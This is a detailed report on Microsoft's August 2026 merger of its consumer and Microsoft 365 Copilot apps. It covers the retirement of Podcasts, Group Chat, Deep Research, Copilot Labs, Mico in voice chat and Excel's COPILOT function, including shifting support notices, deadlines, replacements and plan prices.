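# The Copilot features Microsoft discontinued in its August 2026 app merger

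## The two Copilot apps, their merger, and the features that were cut

Copilot is Microsoft's brand name for its AI assistants, which answer questions, draft text and make images in response to written or spoken requests. Until August 2026, Microsoft ran two apps under the name. The consumer Copilot app was a general chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, and people signed in to it with a personal Microsoft, Google or Apple account. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app accompanied Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, and people used it mainly at work and school. In August 2026, Microsoft began to replace both with one app, the updated Copilot app. In the process, it withdrew Podcasts, Group Chat, Copilot Labs and the consumer version of Deep Research, and removed the animated character Mico from voice conversations. Microsoft also announced the end of an experimental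 Excel worksheet function on the day it announced the merger.

### Two apps under one name

The two apps were never clearly separate. People with a personal account could also use the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, and some used both. People who had the Microsoft 365 Copilot app without a subscription had no Copilot chat in it before the merger. Microsoft's support page about the merger told them they would "now have access to Copilot chat". On Windows, the two apps could sit side by side on the taskbar with nearly the same icon, which Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) calls "silly, confusing and annoying".

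Microsoft had also put Copilot tools into Windows and GitHub, its site for software developers, which left customers unsure which one to open, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts*. The confusion arose partly because separate teams built Copilot for consumers and for businesses until early 2026.

The Copilot features available to consumers also depended on their plan. Anyone could chat, create images and upload files for free, up to a limit. The Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans raised the limits, and the more expensive Microsoft 365 Premium plan added tools such as Researcher, which writes long researched reports. Microsoft kept basic chat free after the merger, but the technology news site GeekWire reported that some users would reach their limits sooner than before. Employers and schools buy Copilot under separate licences.

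### From one organisation to one app

Microsoft merged its Copilot teams before it merged the apps. In March 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou would run the design, engineering and growth of Copilot for both consumers and businesses. Andreou, a former executive at the social media company Snap, would report to Nadella. Suleyman, who had led the consumer side since 2024, would concentrate on building AI models. Suleyman also wrote that he had worked "for a while" on a strategy to unify Copilot, so the idea predated Andreou's appointment.

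The first public account of a single product came on 29 May. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft is building a super app*, cited two unnamed people who knew of the project and described an app that would combine Copilot chat, the GitHub Copilot coding assistant and two tools that carry out work for users: Cowork, which completes tasks, and Autopilot, then an internal name for agents that keep working over long periods. The sources said that Microsoft had found customers disliked moving between its Copilot tools, and that it planned to launch the new app by the end of summer. Microsoft declined to comment, but in June Nadella promised a Copilot super app at the company's Build conference.

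The merger gave Microsoft one app for personal and work accounts, and Microsoft meant to build a larger product, the super app, on top of it. When Microsoft announced the merger on Thursday 13 August, GeekWire wrote that the unified app was a key step but "not, on its own, the launch of the Super App".

Microsoft published the timetable for organisations in Microsoft's *MC1454108* (2026), a notice to the administrators who manage Microsoft 365 for an employer or school:

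- From mid-August, the worldwide rollout on phones and the web, with early access for organisations that wanted to test the Windows and Mac apps.
- From early September, automatic redirection from the old business web address, m365.cloud.microsoft, to copilot.cloud.microsoft. Organisations on a deferred schedule would follow in late September.
- From mid-September, the worldwide rollout on Windows and Mac.

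Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that a small group of users got the change in the week of the announcement. Microsoft began moving consumer accounts more widely on 18 August. It updated them in batches, so two people with the same plan could lose the same feature on different days. Administrators could also install the new desktop app on selected computers from 18 August, according to itelio's *Microsoft Copilot app*.

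### What changed for each kind of account

People who had only the consumer app saw the most change. Microsoft moved them to the updated app automatically on computers and the web, but on a phone they had to download a new app to keep using Copilot. From the new app they could open Word, Excel, Outlook and their files, and connect their email, calendar and online storage. They lost all five features that Microsoft cut from the consumer app.

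Microsoft changed the icon and some of the navigation for people who used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account. Those without a subscription gained chat. Microsoft also combined the chats and content of anyone who had been using both apps with a personal account.

Little changed for work and school users beyond the name, icon and web address. Microsoft left their security and compliance controls as they were. The one task for administrators involved Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity. If an organisation had excluded the old consumer Copilot app from those screenshots, its administrators had to set up the exclusion again for the new app.

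Users can sign in to the updated app with a personal account, a work account or both, and switch between them. Each type of account has a different background colour. Microsoft has promised that data will not pass between the accounts and that employers will not see personal activity. Office Watch still thought it had become easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake. That seems right, because the separation protects stored data but doesn't stop users from entering text in the wrong chat.

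Most consumer content moved with the user's account. Microsoft said this included chats, images and "other content you've created with Copilot". It transferred files that people had shared with the app or generated in it to OneDrive, its online storage service, where extra space requires a paid plan. Microsoft made separate, less generous arrangements for content from the retired features.

GeekWire reported that Copilot Health could be temporarily missing for some consumers while their accounts were in transition, and that Microsoft planned to move heavy users of the feature later so that it would be ready when they arrived. GeekWire corrected its story on this point after Microsoft revised the information it had provided.

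### Where Microsoft announces changes, and what "preview" means

Microsoft told consumers about the changes on support pages, which it can edit at any time, and told organisations through posts in its Message Center. *Excel’s COPILOT function stops working on 14 September*, a note by the consultancy Penta, describes the Message Center as the administrative feed for changes to an organisation's subscription. Each post has a number and shows the date of its last update, and outside websites republish many of them, which makes revisions easier to follow. On 21 August, for example, Microsoft updated its post about the merger to allow more time before the web redirect.

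Microsoft also keeps a public roadmap of planned Microsoft 365 features with expected dates, and warns that everything on it may change. It removes an entry once the feature is generally available, cancelled or postponed, so a missing entry is weak evidence of what happened to the feature.

Microsoft tries out features as previews before general availability, when it releases them to all eligible customers. Customers can get Microsoft 365 previews through the Insider program, which supplies early versions of the software, and through Frontier, which gives early access to experimental AI features. Frontier is open to businesses and, since September 2025, to Personal and Family subscribers using the web versions of Microsoft's apps, where each unfinished feature has a "Frontier" label. A private preview is narrower and may reach only a handful of customers.

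### Whether the merger and the super app are finished

Every stage on Microsoft's merger timetable has started or should have started by now, but the timetable has no end date. At least one step was delayed. Microsoft had first planned to begin redirecting the business web address in late August, but on 2 September Office Watch found that the old address still did not redirect, although the new one worked. By mid-November Microsoft was presenting a single Copilot app as its standard product, which is good evidence that the merger went ahead as planned but weaker evidence that every consumer account has moved.

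The super app has a clearer record. On the earnings call of 29 July Nadella said it would be out that quarter, by GeekWire's account, which meant by the end of September. The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026) gave the looser date of "this year" after the same call. Microsoft unveiled the app on 25 September, inside the tighter deadline. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, described its three sections:

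- Home, which brings together Chat and Cowork.
- Code, where people build apps and dashboards by describing them in plain language.
- Autopilot, an always-on agent to which the user gives a name, a role and a goal.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint also run inside the app.

Few customers could use much of this in September. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that most of the new features were going out through an early-test program and that Microsoft had set no date for general availability. Four days later, Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Code would enter Frontier at the end of the month, Home would follow there in the coming weeks, and Autopilot would begin in private preview.

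By 17 November Microsoft had released part of the app. Spataro announced at the company's Ignite conference that Home and the built-in Office apps were generally available (*Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). Code was to follow "in the coming weeks", and Autopilot was only starting to reach Frontier customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) checked the conference announcements one by one and found that 76 of 215 features were generally available, most of them for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. For Microsoft 365 users, the practical additions were Home and the Office apps, with Code due in December. Microsoft had kept its September date for the unveiling, but two months later it had not generally released two of the app's three sections, Code and Autopilot.

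The super app does little for the people who lost features in August. Herrera described it as a return to business customers after Microsoft tried to win both consumers and businesses. It has a free version, but the full range of features requires a subscription or a workplace licence. Both individuals and companies pay extra, based on usage, for the most autonomous tools.

### The six cuts

Five of the six features cut were in the consumer Copilot app. Podcasts turned websites and documents into AI-generated audio discussions. Deep Research searched the web and assembled long reports. Group Chat let up to 32 people share one conversation with Copilot, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Copilot Fall Update Introduces New Features* (2025). It arrived in the same October 2025 update as Mico, an animated character that reacted during voice conversations. Copilot Labs let users try early experiments.

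The sixth, Excel's COPILOT function, was in neither app. It sent a written prompt from a worksheet cell to an AI model and put the answer in the grid. Microsoft had never released it beyond preview. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* dates the function's announcement to August 2025 and its planned full launch to January 2027. Office Watch noted that the merger did not affect Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, so removing the function was a separate decision, announced on the same date.

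Microsoft withdrew Podcasts from both free and paying users on 18 August, and its *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* gives the same date for Deep Research. For Group Chat, Copilot Labs and Mico's place in voice chat, 18 August was only the earliest possible date. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says these would end for each account when that account was updated. Press reports tended to give one end date for all five consumer cuts, as The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* does with 18 August. The Excel date comes from *MC1454373* (2026), Microsoft's notice to administrators. Microsoft's retirement notices give no launch dates for Podcasts, Deep Research or Copilot Labs.

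| Feature | Launch date | End date | Who had it | Replacement Microsoft named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Not in the notice | 18 August 2026 | Free and paying consumers | None | Retired outright |
| Group Chat | October 2025 | At each account update, from 18 August 2026 | Consumer app users and guests they invited | None | Retired outright |
| Deep Research (consumer) | Not in the notice | 18 August 2026 | Free and paying consumers | Researcher, for Premium subscribers only | Retired, with a partial replacement |
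| Copilot Labs | Not in the notice | At each account update, from 18 August 2026 | Consumer app users worldwide, with differences by location | Frontier and MAI Playground, a Microsoft site for experiments | Retired, with other preview programs in its place |
| Mico in voice chat | October 2025 | At each account update, from August 2026 | Consumer app users who spoke with Copilot | Mico as a tutor in Learn Live; voice chat continues without the character | Moved |
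| Excel's COPILOT function | August 2025, as a preview | 14 September 2026 | Insider and Frontier participants | The Copilot side pane in Excel | Withdrawn while still a preview |

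## What the notices on Podcasts and Group Chat said, and what users lost

Podcasts and Group Chat were the two consumer features that Microsoft retired without replacing them. Users could only save what they had made, and they needed accurate instructions to do so. Microsoft first told Podcasts users that they could not save anything, then offered downloads shortly before the feature shut down. It gave Group Chat users two contradictory accounts of what they would lose.

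### What the two features did

Podcasts produced a spoken conversation between two synthetic voices. A user typed a request such as "create a podcast about dinosaurs", and Copilot made the audio from web content it found through Bing, then sent a phone notification when it was ready. According to *Copilot Podcasts*, an early Microsoft description of the feature, it at first worked only in English, could not use a file or link as a source, and let users go back to only the five most recent podcasts. People who had not signed in could request one podcast a month. Free users who signed in got a limited number each week, and subscribers to the paid Copilot Pro plan could make almost as many as they liked.

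Microsoft later lifted several of these limits. By 2026, Copilot could make podcasts from websites and uploaded documents, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026). Users also had a podcast library and links they could share. A regular user could therefore lose a whole collection, and anyone they had sent links to could lose those podcasts too.

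Opinions of the podcasts differed. In Windows Central's *Microsoft just pulled a Sony*, Sean Endicott described asking for one about American football in the UK and getting two invented hosts who talked through the history of the sport. Endicott found the rhythm unnatural and compared it to bots reading out a Wikipedia page. One host got the name of a European football federation wrong, and listeners had no way to check anything the hosts said. A subscriber on the forum of the Microsoft news site Thurrott had "actually enjoyed" using Podcasts now and then to learn about a topic.

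People joined a group chat through a shared link and all saw the same messages as they arrived. At the launch, The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature* reported that Copilot could summarise the discussion, suggest options and divide up tasks. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Group conversations on Copilot* reported that in an earlier test version, any participant could create an invite link, and guests without a Copilot account could join by typing a name. New participants saw the full chat history. Text and image generation worked in the group, but most of Copilot's advanced features did not.

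Group chats were harder to move than podcasts because Microsoft was moving accounts one at a time. A podcast belonged to the person who requested it, while a group chat held messages, files and images from several people.

### How the Podcasts notice changed

In early July, before Microsoft told customers about the cut, journalists reported on a leaked internal memo from Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, that named Podcasts and Copilot Labs as features to drop. Microsoft had not yet given a retirement date when Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs* advised readers to treat August as the deadline and to download their podcasts or save the share links. Saving the links didn't help, because Microsoft disabled them too. Office Watch also pointed out that podcasts were stored in the user's chat history and expired on the same schedule as other chats, so Copilot had never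 kept them permanently.

Microsoft had issued its own notice by 17 July. The forum post, *Copilot Podcast feature going away*, came from a Microsoft 365 Premium subscriber who had received an email about the retirement that day. The post linked to a Q&A page on Microsoft's support site, and Microsoft later edited that page.

In the version of the notice online on 22 July, Microsoft said users could not export or save their podcasts because Podcasts "did not include an option to export or save them outside the experience". Old podcasts would become unavailable after 18 August, and shared links would stop working. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Copilot Deep Research and Podcasts* called the Podcasts cut "more problematic" than the loss of Deep Research, because people could still open their old research reports and export them to Word.

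By 8 August Microsoft had changed the answer to "Yes" and told users to open Copilot on the web, go to their podcast library and choose Download from each podcast's menu. It left the rest of the text unchanged, including the warning about shared links, and added no note that the answer had changed.

The text was still the same on 18 November, three months after the retirement. In it, Microsoft confirmed that old podcasts and shared links would not be accessible after the cutoff. But it left the download instructions in the present tense, so a reader in November could think that downloads were still possible. The instructions suggest they were not, because Microsoft recommended saving podcasts before the retirement and offered no way to recover them afterwards.

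### How long users had to download their podcasts

Users had between 10 and 27 days, ending on 18 August, to download their podcasts after Microsoft published instructions for doing so. The longer figure assumes that Microsoft changed its answer from "No" to "Yes" on 22 July, straight after the last known copy with "No". The shorter one assumes that it made the change on 8 August, the date of the first known copy with "Yes". The download button may have appeared in the app a little before or after the text changed, so these figures measure how long the instructions were available rather than how long the button existed.

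Some users may have had less time. Microsoft advised those who would move before the retirement to download their podcasts before "moving to the new Copilot experience". The small group whose accounts moved first, in the week of 13 August, were testers in the Windows Insider program, according to GeekWire. One of them could have had as little as about five days to download their podcasts.

Users who opened Microsoft's email in July, followed the link and read that nothing could be saved had no reason to check the page again. The download option became widely known only when reporters covered the app merger on 13 August, five days before the end. On the last day, Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot* was still correcting reports that users could not save their podcasts.

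There was also no bulk export, as Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features* noted, so a person with 60 podcasts had to use the menu 60 times to save them all. People who listened on a phone had to do this on the website.

### Windows Central's criticism

Windows Central published Endicott's criticism on 20 July, when Microsoft's answer was still "No". Endicott compared the plan with Sony's removal of films and television programmes that customers had bought. Endicott accepted that losing purchases was worse than losing AI-generated audio, but saw both as part of a trend of technology companies taking away people's control over their content.

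Endicott argued that a company confident enough to release Podcasts "should be confident enough to let people keep podcasts that were created". Endicott acknowledged that Copilot had never let people download podcasts, so Microsoft would have had to build a new function for a feature it was about to close. Endicott also doubted that Podcasts was popular and didn't think much of the results.

Microsoft then did roughly what Endicott had asked for. It added a download option, which addressed the central complaint that the audio would vanish with no way to keep it. The option did not help people who had a shared link but no access to the original library, or users who missed the change. Microsoft has not explained why it added the option. The timing fits a response to criticism, but Microsoft could equally have been working on downloads already.

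### Two incompatible notices about Group Chat

Microsoft described the end of Group Chat on two support pages: its FAQ about retiring features and its general page about the app update.

As of 13 August, Microsoft said in its FAQ that users would lose their group chat history. Threads, messages and content, including images, "will not carry forward after your account updates". Microsoft told users to copy important messages into a document and download any images before their accounts updated.

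On its app-update page, as of 15 August, Microsoft promised that group chats would move. Each would "appear as a one to one conversation with Copilot", with the user's own messages and creations still available. Users would lose the other participants' prompts and files, and could no longer continue the chat as a group. Microsoft advised people there to download media that others had shared, but gave no advice about copying text.

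These two statements can't both be right. Microsoft edited the FAQ's Group Chat answers at some point between 13 and 28 August, so the FAQ isn't simply an old page it forgot about. Microsoft added that account updates would begin on 18 August, and that guests would lose access to a group chat once their own accounts had updated. It kept the statement that threads and messages would not carry forward.

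### One trip plan under each notice

Suppose three friends, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, used a group chat to plan a week in Portugal. Ruth gave the dates and budget and asked Copilot for an itinerary. Tomas asked it to compare three hotels and shared a photo of a train timetable. Ines had it draw an illustrated map. After her account is updated, Ruth looks for the plan.

| What was in the group chat | What Ruth has left under the FAQ | What Ruth has left under the app-update page |
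|---|---|---|
| Her dates and budget | Nothing | Kept, in a one-to-one chat |
| The itinerary she asked for | Nothing | Kept, in the same chat |
| Tomas's hotel question | Nothing | Nothing |
| Copilot's hotel comparison | Nothing | Unclear |
| Tomas's photo of the timetable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ines's map | Nothing | Nothing |

It is unclear whether Ruth kept the hotel comparison. Copilot wrote it, but in reply to Tomas, and Microsoft excluded "prompts and artifacts shared or created by other participants". If she kept the answer without the question, her conversation would have gaps. If she lost both, she could be missing the part of the plan she most needed.

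According to the app-update page, Tomas would keep his question and photo in his account, and Ines would keep her map in hers, so the friends could rebuild most of the plan by comparing their three chats. According to the FAQ, none of them would have anything unless someone had saved it first.

The FAQ's advice was safer for Ruth to follow. She would have copied the text and downloaded the images, so she would have had both whichever page was right. If she had followed only the app-update page, she would have saved the photo and the map but relied on Microsoft to move her itinerary, which she would have lost if the FAQ was correct.

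### Which version came true

News reports split the same way Microsoft's pages did, mostly by publication date. On 13 August GeekWire wrote that threads, messages and images would disappear, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* reported the same loss. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) repeated it a day later, citing The Verge. Shortly before the cutoff, The Next Web told readers to copy anything they wanted to keep into a document.

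From 18 August, reports described a milder change. Notebookcheck wrote that the conversations "do not vanish" but turn into one-to-one chats. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft unifies Copilot apps* (2026) reported the conversion on 19 August, as did Office Watch later in the month.

Microsoft appears to have announced a change of plan around 14 or 15 August and never updated the FAQ. But the milder reports closely follow the wording of the app-update page, and none of these outlets described opening a converted group chat, so their reports are better evidence of what Microsoft was promising than of what it did.

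The most recent account, Xcelcor's *Old Copilot chats must move by December 31* (2026), suggests otherwise. It drew on Microsoft's help pages as they stood on 4 December and reported that group chats "weren't carried forward" after 18 August. Xcelcor listed Microsoft's page about the app update among its sources, so Microsoft may have replaced the milder promise on that page. But Xcelcor's sentence is short and could refer to the feature rather than the old conversations.

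In a thread listed on Microsoft Tech Community's *copilot chat* page, one person reported that all their old chats disappeared when the new Copilot arrived, and that new ones kept vanishing unless they saved the direct link. This complaint is about ordinary chats, which Microsoft had promised to move, so it is little evidence of what happened to group chats. But it shows that a conversation could be missing because of a fault in the transfer rather than a deliberate deletion.

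The FAQ and Xcelcor's account together make the full loss slightly more likely than the conversion. A report from someone who used Group Chat before August and has since checked their chat list would be stronger evidence.

Microsoft will let people move old chats and content from personal accounts until 31 December 2026, according to Xcelcor, and anything left after that cannot be moved. People who have not yet signed in to the updated app should therefore do so soon. If Microsoft did convert group chats, the deadline presumably applies to them too. Xcelcor found no export tool for chat history in Microsoft's help pages and recommended copying important conversations into a document.

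### How much warning people got

Podcasts users had at least 32 days' warning, from the email of 17 July to the cutoff on 18 August. They could have learned about the cutoff from that email, Microsoft's support page or the technology press. One subscriber's post doesn't show how many people Microsoft emailed, or whether free users were among them.

Group Chat users had five days between the earliest known notice, the FAQ of 13 August, and the 18th, when accounts began to move more widely. Two July articles support the August date for the notice, since neither mentioned Group Chat. Thurrott's article about upcoming retirements covered only Deep Research and Podcasts, and Office Watch's report on the memo named Podcasts and Copilot Labs.

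Because Microsoft updated accounts in batches, many people had longer than five days. But Microsoft told them only that timing would vary, so the safe course was to save everything by 18 August. The Insiders who moved in the week of the announcement may have had almost no time.

Microsoft relied on its support pages and press coverage to tell users about Group Chat's retirement. It also said that guests who opened a group chat through an invite link "may see a notice" about it. There is no known email to Group Chat users like the one about Podcasts, and people don't usually read support pages for a feature that is working.

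OpenAI closed the equivalent feature in ChatGPT more gently. From 9 July 2026 it stopped people from creating or joining group chats but left existing ones in place, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Users in the UK could only read their existing chats, while users elsewhere could keep sending messages for a while before theirs became read-only too. Members could still open the messages, files and images in a read-only chat and could request an export, so nobody had to act before a deadline to preserve their history.

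OpenAI had an easier job because it wasn't merging two apps at the time. Still, a read-only archive would have spared Microsoft's users the five-day rush and the uncertainty about whose messages would be kept.

### PDF Audio Overviews, and the audio features left for work accounts

Microsoft withdrew a similar audio feature in October. Audio Overviews for PDFs let people open a document in the Copilot mobile app, tap a headphone icon and listen to two synthetic speakers discuss it. The feature was available to Copilot Premium users but not Copilot Basic users, according to *Retirement of PDF Audio Overviews in the Copilot mobile app* (2026) on Topedia Blog, which covers Microsoft 365 for administrators.

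Topedia Blog published its post on 25 October and gave the planned retirement date as 30 October, again five days later, although Microsoft may have told administrators earlier. Users again could no longer play the audio they had already made. The blog suggested writing down a document's key points or saving a summary another way before then, and described no download option. Users lost less than with Podcasts in one respect, because they still had the PDF and could read it or have another tool summarise it.

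Neither retirement covers two other audio features for work accounts. OneDrive gained audio overviews of Word and PDF files in 2025, on the web from May and on phones from July, according to Cloudscout's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Users with a Copilot licence get a short spoken summary like a radio bulletin by default, and can switch to a podcast style with two speakers. The October retirement applied to PDFs in the Copilot mobile app, so it doesn't by itself remove the OneDrive version.

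Copilot Notebooks, where people gather material on a subject for Copilot to work from, also gained audio overviews. In August 2025 Microsoft began letting users save these to OneDrive and then download or share them, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (2025). A saved overview should remain playable even if Microsoft later withdraws the tool that made it. Both descriptions date from 2025, so an organisation that depends on either feature should check that it still works.

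## What replaced Deep Research, Mico and Copilot Labs

Microsoft replaced Deep Research with Researcher, which costs consumers at least $19.99 a month, and moved Mico from voice chat to a tutoring feature. It closed Copilot Labs and pointed users to two other places to try early AI tools, though neither fully replaces it.

### What Deep Research did

Microsoft presented Deep Research in April 2025, during its 50th anniversary celebrations, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Its reports cited sources and, as of October 2025, took up to 10 minutes to produce, according to Microsoft's *Conversation modes*. Think Deeper, the next slowest mode, took up to 10 seconds.

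At launch, anyone could run five Deep Research queries a month without a Microsoft account, and paying subscribers had no limit, according to a news report republished by Storyfa. Microsoft later required people to sign in. After it introduced the Premium plan in October 2025, Personal and Family subscribers could use Deep Research 15 times a month, and Premium subscribers had 25 tasks a month to divide among Deep Research, Researcher and a data tool called Analyst, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Expands for Personal & Family Plans*.

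Premium subscribers therefore already had both research tools, which did much the same job, and they kept one after August 2026. Other users were left without either.

### What Microsoft promised each group of users

Microsoft announced the retirement on a support page that was online by 21 July 2026, when Thurrott reported it, so users had at least four weeks' notice. Microsoft told them they didn't need to do anything before 18 August, because it would not delete their saved research.

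Some users may have lost Deep Research early. On 22 July, Sean Endicott tried to start a report for Windows Central's *Free Copilot is turning into a demo*, and Copilot replied that Deep Research mode was no longer available. Endicott concluded that Microsoft was already phasing it out, though this was one attempt on one account, and chatbots are not always right about their own features. Anyone who had planned to run their last reports in mid-August could have been too late.

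What people kept depended on their plan. The prices below are the regular US monthly prices that Microsoft listed in late November 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price | Old Deep Research reports | New long reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | Not deleted, but Microsoft does not say where to find them | No |
| Personal | $9.99 | In chat history | No |
| Family | $12.99 | In chat history | No |
| Premium | $19.99 | In Researcher | Yes, with Researcher |
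| Pro (new in October 2026) | $99.99 | In Researcher | Yes, with Researcher |

Free users have to infer what will happen to their reports from general statements. Microsoft promised to keep existing reports and let people open them in Word, but didn't mention any subscription plan. CentrumXP took this to mean that all users could export their reports, but Microsoft told only subscribers how to find old ones. On its page about the app merger, Microsoft said that users' chats would move to the updated app but that deep research content "may be handled differently".

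Free users' reports probably moved with the rest of their chats, since Personal and Family subscribers' reports did. Microsoft had still not confirmed this in December, when its help page about Researcher again gave directions only for subscribers. Free users who want to keep a report should find it before the 31 December deadline for moving old chats and save it as a Word document.

A Word copy is also useful to Premium subscribers. Microsoft told them to look for old reports in Researcher but did not explain where the reports would go if a subscriber moved to a cheaper plan.

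### How Researcher compares with Deep Research

Microsoft describes Deep Research and Researcher as "very similar experiences". A user gives Researcher a topic or question, and it may prompt them to choose a focus before it starts. It gathers material and writes a report with sections, cited sources and sometimes charts. In the updated app, users can open it by pressing the plus sign in the chat box and choosing "Research a topic" under Insights.

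Researcher differs from Deep Research mainly in that it can search a person's files, emails, meetings and chats as well as the web, but Microsoft says it does this wider search "at work". A Premium subscriber researching a holiday or a medical condition at home may therefore get little from Researcher that Deep Research didn't already provide. Endicott, too, thought Microsoft had built Researcher for business users.

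Microsoft gives more detail about the work version in its FAQ. According to a March 2026 copy, simple reports took less than five minutes and highly complex ones 10 to 45 minutes, and each employee could make 25 requests a month. The tool could not take images as input, whereas Microsoft had advertised that Deep Research could combine information from documents and images. Microsoft may have changed these details since March, and they may not all apply to personal accounts.

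Microsoft no longer publishes a numerical limit on Researcher use for consumers. Its limits table, last updated in October 2026, gives Premium subscribers "extensive usage", which could be more or less than the 25 shared tasks a month they had in 2025. Subscribers can check their remaining allowance in their Microsoft account, but people deciding whether to buy Premium can't find out how many reports they would get.

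Microsoft (2025) launched Premium at $19.99 a month with Researcher included, and Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every individual* showed the same regular price in late November 2026. Moving to Premium would cost a Personal subscriber $10 more a month and a Family subscriber $7 more. A Personal subscriber who upgrades to get one long report a month would in effect pay $10 for each report. Microsoft offers a one-month free trial of Premium in some regions, which would be enough for an occasional project.

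People who stay on a cheaper plan still have Copilot's quicker modes. A later version of Microsoft's page about conversation modes lists Think Deeper and a Search mode that gives current answers from the web. Neither is meant for a report that takes several minutes to research. Rival chatbots are a closer match. CentrumXP noted in July that ChatGPT and Gemini still had similar research tools, and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Copilot’s free Deep Research AI tool is going away* suggested seven free alternatives.

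Endicott objected that Microsoft had moved a free feature to a paid plan without first improving it, and thought the company should have kept a basic version free and charged for a more capable one. The comparison largely supports this criticism for home users, because the clearest improvement in Researcher is its access to work data.

### Whether access to Researcher has changed since August

In October, Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Pro, a new plan that includes Researcher, for $99.99 a month with no annual discount. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026), the main extras over Premium were more cloud storage and more Copilot use, which Microsoft did not quantify. Upgrading from Premium to Pro for research alone makes little sense, because Microsoft's limits table lists "extensive usage" of Researcher for both plans. Pro has higher stated limits for other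 tools, such as voice chat and Cowork.

Free, Personal and Family users still can't use Researcher. In a May 2026 copy of its marketing page *The depth of an expert. The speed of AI*, Microsoft invited people to "get Researcher and more AI features" in Personal, Family and Premium plans. The page was probably wrong, because Office Watch had listed Researcher as unavailable on Personal and Family in 2025, and Microsoft's October limits table shows the same.

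Premium covers up to six people, but only the subscription's owner can use its AI features. Microsoft plans to change this. *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits* (Giret, 2026) reported on 9 October that everyone on a Family or Premium plan would get AI features. Five days later, *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (Office Watch, 2026) described an email in which Microsoft told subscribers that each household would share a single allowance. Microsoft did not give the allowance's size or a starting date, and in late November its plans page still listed Copilot features as available only to the owner.

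If Microsoft goes ahead, a Premium subscriber's relatives may be able to use Researcher at no extra charge, although each report would use some of the household's allowance. Nothing in the reported email suggests that Microsoft will add Researcher to the Family plan itself.

### Mico's move from voice chat to Learn Live

Mico, the animated character in voice chat, was a blob that changed colour and expression in response to the conversation. When Mico launched, Windows Central suggested it might help people who felt awkward talking to a computer. Tapping it enough times turned it into Clippy, the animated paperclip from older versions of Office.

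Microsoft at first offered Mico only in the US and turned it on by default, though users could turn it off, according to a copy of The Verge's launch report (*Microsoft mico copilot ai assistant clippy*, thevergetoday.pages.dev). In that report, Jacob Andreou described Mico as a "cute orb" that people would build a connection with. Andreou was running Copilot when Microsoft removed Mico from voice chat less than a year later.

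Microsoft announced the move on 13 August 2026, in the same support FAQ as the end of Group Chat. It said it would roll out the change in waves from August, and its answers about Mico were unchanged on 28 August.

Microsoft moved Mico into Learn Live, a feature it had introduced alongside the character in October 2025, where Mico now works as a spoken tutor. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* treated the move as a demotion. For people who used Mico only for casual conversation, it was closer to a removal, because they would now have to start a lesson to see the character. Microsoft said in its FAQ that it had no further details to share about whether Mico would return to voice chat.

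Users lost the colours and looks they had saved for Mico. Microsoft suggested taking screenshots of their favourites.

Voice chat itself continued, and Microsoft said past voice conversations would move with the rest of a user's chat history. The limits may have changed. In 2025, Office Watch listed no limit on voice chat in the Copilot app for Personal and Family subscribers. Microsoft's October 2026 table lists "standard usage" for them, which is less than Premium or Pro subscribers get, but doesn't include a number.

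### What Copilot Labs offered and what its users could lose

Microsoft launched Copilot Labs on 1 October 2024 to try out ideas with users before deciding what to do with them, according to its *Introducing Copilot Labs and Copilot Vision* (2024). In one experiment, an AI model generated a playable imitation of the shooting game Quake II, producing each new moment in response to the player's input. Another, Copilot 3D, turned a single picture into a 3D model that people could use in a game or print, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot 3D Turns a Single Image Into a Printable, Game-Ready 3D*. Others produced audio clips.

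At least one experiment survived the closure of Labs. In July 2025 Microsoft's Labs site listed Copilot Vision, which can look at what a user is browsing and answer questions about it. Vision was still in Microsoft's table of subscriber features in October 2026. Office Watch said most Labs ideas never became regular features, but still called the closure "a shame" because Labs had let Microsoft test unfinished features before releasing them widely.

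Andreou's leaked memo had named Labs in early July, but Microsoft gave its own notice in the FAQ of 13 August. The company warned that 3D models, audio clips and other Labs creations would not carry forward, and told users to download them before their accounts updated.

That warning was easy to miss. On the merger page as it stood on 15 August, Microsoft promised to move most user content and listed Group Chat, Podcasts and Deep Research among the features going away, but not Labs. The page linked to more information about content from retired features, but someone with saved 3D models who checked only the list could reasonably have expected to keep them.

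### What Frontier and MAI Playground offer instead

Microsoft told Labs users that it expected to offer early features through Frontier and MAI Playground, and that these features might differ from those in Labs. Frontier is closer to Labs in purpose, and Microsoft was still promoting it to individual customers in late November. But those customers need a Microsoft 365 subscription, so Frontier doesn't replace Labs for people who use Copilot for free.

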